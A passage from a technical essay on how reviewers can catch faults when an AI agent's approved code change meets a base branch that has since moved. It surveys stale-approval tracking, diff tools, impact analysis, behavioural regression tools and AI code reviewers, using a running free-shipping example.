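| A perfect choice | 80.7% | 100% |

BabelRTS missed affected tests in about half the commits to pylint, a program that loads many of its parts while running. EkstaP missed none but could skip few tests. Importing one part of a Python package often loads much of the rest, so the average test file imported 83% of the project's source files. A cone based on complete file imports would be nearly as broad, so almost any change would undo almost any approval.

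Wang and colleagues' NameRTS tracks dependencies between functions instead of files. If a test uses the name `total`, NameRTS counts every function named `total` as a dependency, then does the same for the names those functions use, and so on. This alone would include far too many functions, so NameRTS uses records of earlier test runs, among other things, to remove unlikely dependencies. A tool like Assay could use the same approach to compute smaller cones, although Wang and colleagues tested it only for choosing which tests to run.

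EA-Graph also depends on a complete record. If the record omits a value that a behaviour reads, a change to that value triggers no warning, and the claim still looks sound. Hsu and colleagues suggest comparing the values that the code reads with those the agent consulted when it verified the claim. In one session, this comparison revealed a shared function that no earlier record had included.

Cone hashes also cover only files in the repository, so if the operator changes the production limit from 100 to 0, the approval of ships_free() stays fresh. Tiwari and colleagues suggest including library lockfiles and infrastructure plans in future. EA-Graph's model allows for settings and databases, but its test used only values in source files. If an agent isn't allowed to read the production limit, "unprovable" would be the right verdict for any claim that depends on it.

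### Whether a stale mark changes the decision

No study has yet shown that people make better decisions with any of these tools. Tiwari and colleagues measured hashes and scripted checks, without human or AI reviewers. Hsu and colleagues tested only AI models.

Research on AI agents suggests that a bare warning may not be enough. In an example from Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more free. Someone lowers the limit to 50, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. They tested three models on 40 tasks in which a document changed after the agent had read it:

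| What the agent received after the change | Tasks answered correctly, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 to 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 23 to 31 |
| A diff that it had to read before answering | 31 to 38 |
| The current text in place of the old text | 40 |

The tasks were questions about documents, not code reviews, and nobody can overwrite what a human reviewer remembers. But the results suggest that a reviewer should see what has changed, not just a mark saying that an approval is stale.

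A tool that cancels fewer approvals might also lead reviewers to take each cancellation more seriously. The Bashi AI engineer who re-approved unchanged diffs with almost no effort might have reviewed them more carefully if the requests had been rarer and better targeted, but nobody has tested this.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) plans an experiment in which developers review agents' changes. They will see the diff alone or with one of three additions: the original prompt, a short explanation or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. None of the four versions lists what has changed since an earlier approval.

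## Tools that show reviewers what a change does in context

The shop's reviewer needs to know that total() now returns cents, which isn't in the diff. Existing tools could reveal this. Some compare one round of review with the next, some trace which code a change can reach, and some run two versions of the program side by side. Whether they help in the shop depends mostly on which versions of the code someone gives them.

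### What changed since the last review

GitHub's *More code review tools* (2016) introduced a marker that takes reviewers to whatever has changed in a pull request since their last review. Reviewers can also mark a file as viewed, and GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that the mark disappears if the file changes. Neither feature alerts reviewers when a colleague edits total() on the base branch, because the agent's branch hasn't changed.

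Updating the branch doesn't help much either. According to GitHub's *Branches*, a pull request shows a "three-dot" diff, which compares the head with the most recent commit that both branches share. Once somebody merges S′ into the agent's branch, that shared commit is S′, and the diff again contains only the agent's function and test. GitHub prefers this view because a direct comparison with the latest base would change whenever the base did and make it harder to see what the pull request adds.

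Git's own `git range-diff` command compares two rounds of a change. It pairs each old commit with the new commit that has the most similar patch, then shows how the patches differ. If they are identical, it prints an equals sign. A patch includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, so the command can show a base change next to the agent's lines, but not one to total(), which is in another file. If the team merges the base into the branch instead of rebasing, the command skips the merge by default. An option includes merges, but a merge without textual conflicts then appears as an empty diff.

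Gerrit, another review system, keeps every version of a change as a numbered patch set. A guide from RDO, an open-source community, describes how a reviewer can compare one patch set with another, such as 11 with 10. If the author rebased in between, a plain comparison would also include other people's work. After a 2017 improvement, Gerrit computes the difference between the two bases, which is the context delta for the code, and uses it to decide what to leave out. It marks the parts of the comparison that clearly come from that difference and hides any file that contains nothing else.

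| Comparison | What the reviewer sees after the cents change |
|---|---|
| GitHub's pull request diff | The agent's function and test, as before |
| `git range-diff` after a rebase | An equals sign |
| Gerrit's patch sets after a rebase | No changed files |
| A plain diff of the old and new heads | The cents change, among all the other changes from the base |

The first three show what the author has changed, which is reasonable to ask. The last one contains the missing fact, but the reviewer would have to find it among all the other merges. To make the last one useful, a tool would have to pick out the merged changes that the agent's code depends on.

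### Which code a change can reach

Change impact analysis looks for other code that an edit may affect. The simplest form follows references from total() to its callers, then to their callers, and so on. The reviewer gets a list of functions or tests, which can be long. An early Java tool, Chianti, flagged an average of 52% of one program's unit tests as affected by changes to the program.

Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, tried to predict only which other code developers will have to edit after a change. For instance, if a method starts sorting its results differently, callers that relied on the old order need an update. The researchers labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code from 22 Java projects by hand, separating the edits that a bug report called for from the further edits those made necessary. Their tool, katIA, lists code connected to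 the initial edits and uses three AI agents to refine the list.

The best version scored 29.1% on F1, a measure that is high only when a tool finds most of the right code and little else. With looser matching of names, it scored 33.3%, compared with 25.0% for an earlier tool. In a previous test, GPT-5 with a simple prompt had a median score of zero.

Finding the callers of total() is much easier than knowing which of them an edit will break. Even a perfect tool would have missed the shop's fault if the colleague had run it on the cents change, because ships_free() was still on an unmerged branch. To catch it, the tool would have to start from the agent's diff, list what ships_free() calls, and report anything on the list that has changed since the approval. Assay's cone hashes do this for whole modules, but a reviewer needs the name of the function and the lines that changed.

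References also don't extend beyond the repository. If the warehouse's software requests an order total from the shop over the network, the shop's code may not mention the warehouse.

### Running two versions on the same inputs

A behavioural comparison runs the old and new code on the same inputs and reports any difference in the results. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, describes a tool for Python projects, Testora, that works in four steps:

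1. A language model reads the diff and writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions.
2. Testora runs them on the version just before the change and on the version with the change applied.
3. It repeats any run that gave different results, and discards differences that don't recur.
4. A language model reads the title, description, commit messages and discussion of the pull request, and judges whether each remaining difference was intended.

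A pull request to SciPy, a scientific library, was meant to add support for other kinds of array. It also changed the entropy that one function calculated for the same list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description called for this change, so Testora reported it, and the developers later fixed the bug. In all, Testora found 19 faults that developers had merged without noticing.

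The fourth step is the weakest. Of 164 differences that Pradel labelled by hand, 139 were intended. When the model was asked a single question about intent, it caught 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of the differences it flagged were unintended. When it was asked five narrower questions, it caught 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of those it flagged were unintended.

Finding differences has since become easier. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces the calls that lead to a changed function, so that the model knows how to reach it from the program's public functions. The tool found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. Most changes are supposed to alter something, though, so most of the differences shown to a reviewer would be intended. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Testora's classifier flagged seven of those, and five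 were real faults.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to look for serious faults before a change merges. A model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants each of those mistakes in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the proposed change. To save computing, it runs overnight and only on changes that another program has rated high-risk. Automated filters cut the results people had to check by about 70%. Over about six weeks, the team asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of the bugs would have caused serious failures.

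*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that depended on code outside the diff. A developer of yt-dlp, a video downloader, added a check to skip videos with dead links. The check passed a specially wrapped address to an existing function that accepts only ordinary ones, so it rejected working videos too. The paper's tool, ORION, lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same before it writes any tests. For this change, it listed downloading working videos as behaviour that should stay the same, and a test of that failed on the new version.

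Fu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 77 pull requests that introduced a fault and 77 that apparently did not. The counts below for this benchmark are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Tool | Where | Correct alarms | False or unconfirmed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's system | 41 questions to engineers | 8 | 33 |
| DiffTestGen | 70 pull requests | 5 | 2 |
| ORION | 1,459 merged pull requests | 9 | 10 |
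| ORION | Benchmark | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | Benchmark | 32 | 13 |
| Testora | Benchmark | 18 | 16 |
| Codex | Benchmark | 14 | 10 |

ORION caught the most faults in the benchmark but also flagged 44% of the changes that had no fault. If one change in a hundred had a fault, then at the benchmark's rates ORION would catch about six of the ten faults in 1,000 changes and raise around 440 false alarms.

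ORION's record on recently merged changes looks far better, with only 28 warnings for 1,459 pull requests. Nine no longer applied because the code had changed again. Of the other 19, nine were apparently real bugs, and maintainers confirmed eight of those. This result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where the warning rate would have produced more than 600 warnings for the same number of pull requests. The study of merged changes also can't show how many faults ORION missed. On 33 benchmark changes that each edited a single function, ORION found only 2 of 12 faults. *PatchGuru* (2026), which turns a pull request's description into runnable checks, also found only 2.

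These tools take about 12 to 16 minutes per change and cost between a fraction of a cent and about 23 cents. A team could therefore afford to run one again just before the merge, which in the shop makes all the difference:

| Versions compared | 20-dollar order in the first | 20-dollar order in the second |
|---|---|---|
| S and S+d, when the agent opens the pull request | pays shipping | pays shipping |
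| S′ and S′+d, just before the merge | pays shipping | ships free |
| S+d and S′+d, the approved version and the one about to merge | pays shipping | ships free |

The first two comparisons have to use an older function, such as the checkout, because ships_free() doesn't exist in S or S′. The third can call ships_free() directly, and it also makes it easier to judge whether a difference was intended. Nobody asked for a different free-shipping rule between the approval and the merge, so any difference in what ships_free() returns is worth checking. Some differences will be harmless, such as when a colleague deliberately corrects how total() handles discounts. None of these studies tested the third comparison.

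### Trying the change on realistic data

Generated tests suit code that takes an input and returns a result. Fu and colleagues warn that ORION may miss faults involving complicated data, caches or remote services. A team can run the change in an environment closer to the live system to find those faults.

A preview deployment builds the agent's branch and gives it a temporary web address, where the shop's owner could place a test order. Developers can similarly open a pull request in a GitHub Codespace, a temporary development machine. But the owner would see the free-shipping fault only if the system rebuilt the preview from S′+d.

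A migration rehearsal runs a planned database change on a copy of the live database. Suppose the colleague also wanted to store every price in cents. The rehearsal might reveal a few products with no price, or show that the conversion locks the orders table for ten minutes. The reviewer sees the errors, the running time and some totals from before and after the change. The copy goes out of date as the live database changes, so a rehearsal from last month may miss problems with products added since.

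To replay traffic, a program records real requests to the live shop and sends them to both versions. Yesterday's orders would include many at around 20 dollars, so nobody would have to think of testing that amount. The replay must not charge cards or send parcels, and the team has to remove customers' names and addresses first. Recorded requests can't test a new page, because no customer has visited it yet.

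All three methods can still run with settings that differ from production's, as the shop's free-shipping limit did. A reviewer therefore needs to know which settings and data came from production, and when.

### AI reviewers that read the repository

Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot had done more than 60 million reviews by mid-2026, and that agents took part in over a fifth of all reviews on GitHub. Many of the performance figures for such products come from their makers. Anthropic reported that its engineers marked under 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests receiving a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%. In one benchmark, Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit 44%, though Greptile also raised more false alarms. In another, CodeRabbit found more bugs than any other product tested, and about half its comments were correct. A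 team can't learn much from such rankings without a trial on its own code.

Anthropic's 1% also doesn't count the bugs its reviewer missed or the comments that engineers ignored without marking. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too wordy or complex that often. The figure for missed issues is based on opinion, but it fits the CRBugBench results, in which even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the bugs. To improve the comments, 55% of developers had written instructions for their own repository or team, and 46% had given the reviewer access to code or documentation.

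The comments also cover more than faults. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for reorganising code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. The study does not report whether the comments were right. A busy reviewer could easily miss a comment about total() among several about tidier code.

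To catch the shop's fault, the team would also have to rerun the AI reviewer on S′+d, preferably with a list of what has changed.

### A review page for the shop

The page below is an illustration, and no product generates it. It puts the context delta first and the diff last because the reviewer has already read the diff.

```text
ILLUSTRATION

Free shipping on orders above 100 dollars
You approved S+d on Monday. S′+d is now waiting to merge.

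CHANGED SINCE YOUR APPROVAL
total() now returns cents instead of dollars. It was updated after this change was written.
  -  return sum(item.price for item in cart)
  +  return sum(round(item.price * 100) for item in cart)
The new function ships_free() calls total().

SAME ORDERS, BOTH VERSIONS    S+d              S′+d
20-dollar order               pays shipping    ships free
120-dollar order              ships free       ships free

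TESTS
1 passed on S′+d. It replaces total() with a fixed value of 20.

NOT CHECKED
Production settings and the currency in the live database.

AGENT'S NOTE, written before total() changed
"total() returns dollars."

PROPOSED CHANGE, same lines as before                      [Show]
16 other merges, none of which changed code it calls       [Show]
```

Most of this can be done with existing methods. Git supplies the versions and the changed lines, code analysis finds the call to total(), and a behavioural comparison fills in the two orders. The words "from dollars to cents" are harder to produce. A program can establish that total() used to return 20 for a certain cart and now returns 2000, but a person or a language model has to work out why. That interpretation could be wrong, so the changed lines appear directly below it.

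### Whether reviewers would read it

The main objection to these tools is that reviewers already have too much to read. If a page warned about every pull request, reviewers would soon click through it without reading, and false alarms would make this happen sooner. Some evidence supports this objection. In Kumar's experiment, AI reviewers did worse when they received more of the surrounding code, and the approval rule that Zhang and colleagues tested interrupted people in 17 of 18 cases.

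But selected information can help. Stengg and colleagues cite a user study by Hanam and colleagues, whose tool shows reviewers how a change to JavaScript code affects the rest of the program and leaves out many of the false connections that simpler analyses report. Developers with this information reviewed code faster and more accurately. This is the most direct evidence here that people use impact information, though the study didn't involve a base that had moved.

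Reviewers also seem to want more explanation of agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the tests had passed. Willingness dropped for all eight kinds of change in the survey, and dropped most for changes meant to leave behaviour alone. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from a person. Reviewers who want an explanation also may not read it carefully.

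At Meta, engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, and Becker and colleagues saw almost no effect on the pace of work. But the team contacted only 41 engineers over about six weeks, each with a short question in a chat. That is weak evidence of how ten such questions a day would affect someone.

Selecting changes more precisely cancels fewer approvals, and it would also leave fewer entries at the top of the page. The tool could shorten that list further by including a change only if the behavioural comparison gives different results, and collapsing the rest. Some real faults would then be collapsed too, because the comparison may not try an input that exposes them.

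### What to take from the agent's summary

The agent that wrote the change can also write a summary of it, which can include information that isn't available anywhere else. Osmani recommends that agents record what they were trying to do and which alternatives they ruled out. He also advises teams to ask, before starting a review, for the test output and proof that someone ran the code.

A summary that was accurate when written can go out of date, as the agent's note about dollars did. The sample page therefore shows when the agent wrote the note and takes the facts above it from the current code.

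Relying on the agent's account of a change's purpose can also hide a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose the owner asked for free shipping on orders above 100 dollars, but the agent misread the task and wrote both the code and the description for orders above 10 dollars. Testora, ORION and Meta's system all use a change's title and description to decide what it was meant to do, so they would probably treat free shipping on a 20-dollar order as intended. Checking the change against the owner's original request would expose the mistake.

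| What the reviewer needs to know | Where the page should get it |
|---|---|
| What the owner wanted | The owner's original request |
| Which version the reviewer approved, and which would merge | Git |
| What the new code calls, and which of it has changed | An analysis of both versions |
| Which tests ran, and on which version | The test system's own record |
| Which functions the tests replaced with stubs | An analysis of the test code |
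| How the behaviour differs | Runs of both versions on the same orders |
| Why the agent chose this approach, and what it assumed | The agent's summary, with its date |

The tool can also check some of the agent's assumptions. If the agent records that total() returns dollars, it can supply a one-line test that total() returns 20 for a 20-dollar cart. The merge queue can then run that test on the real function.
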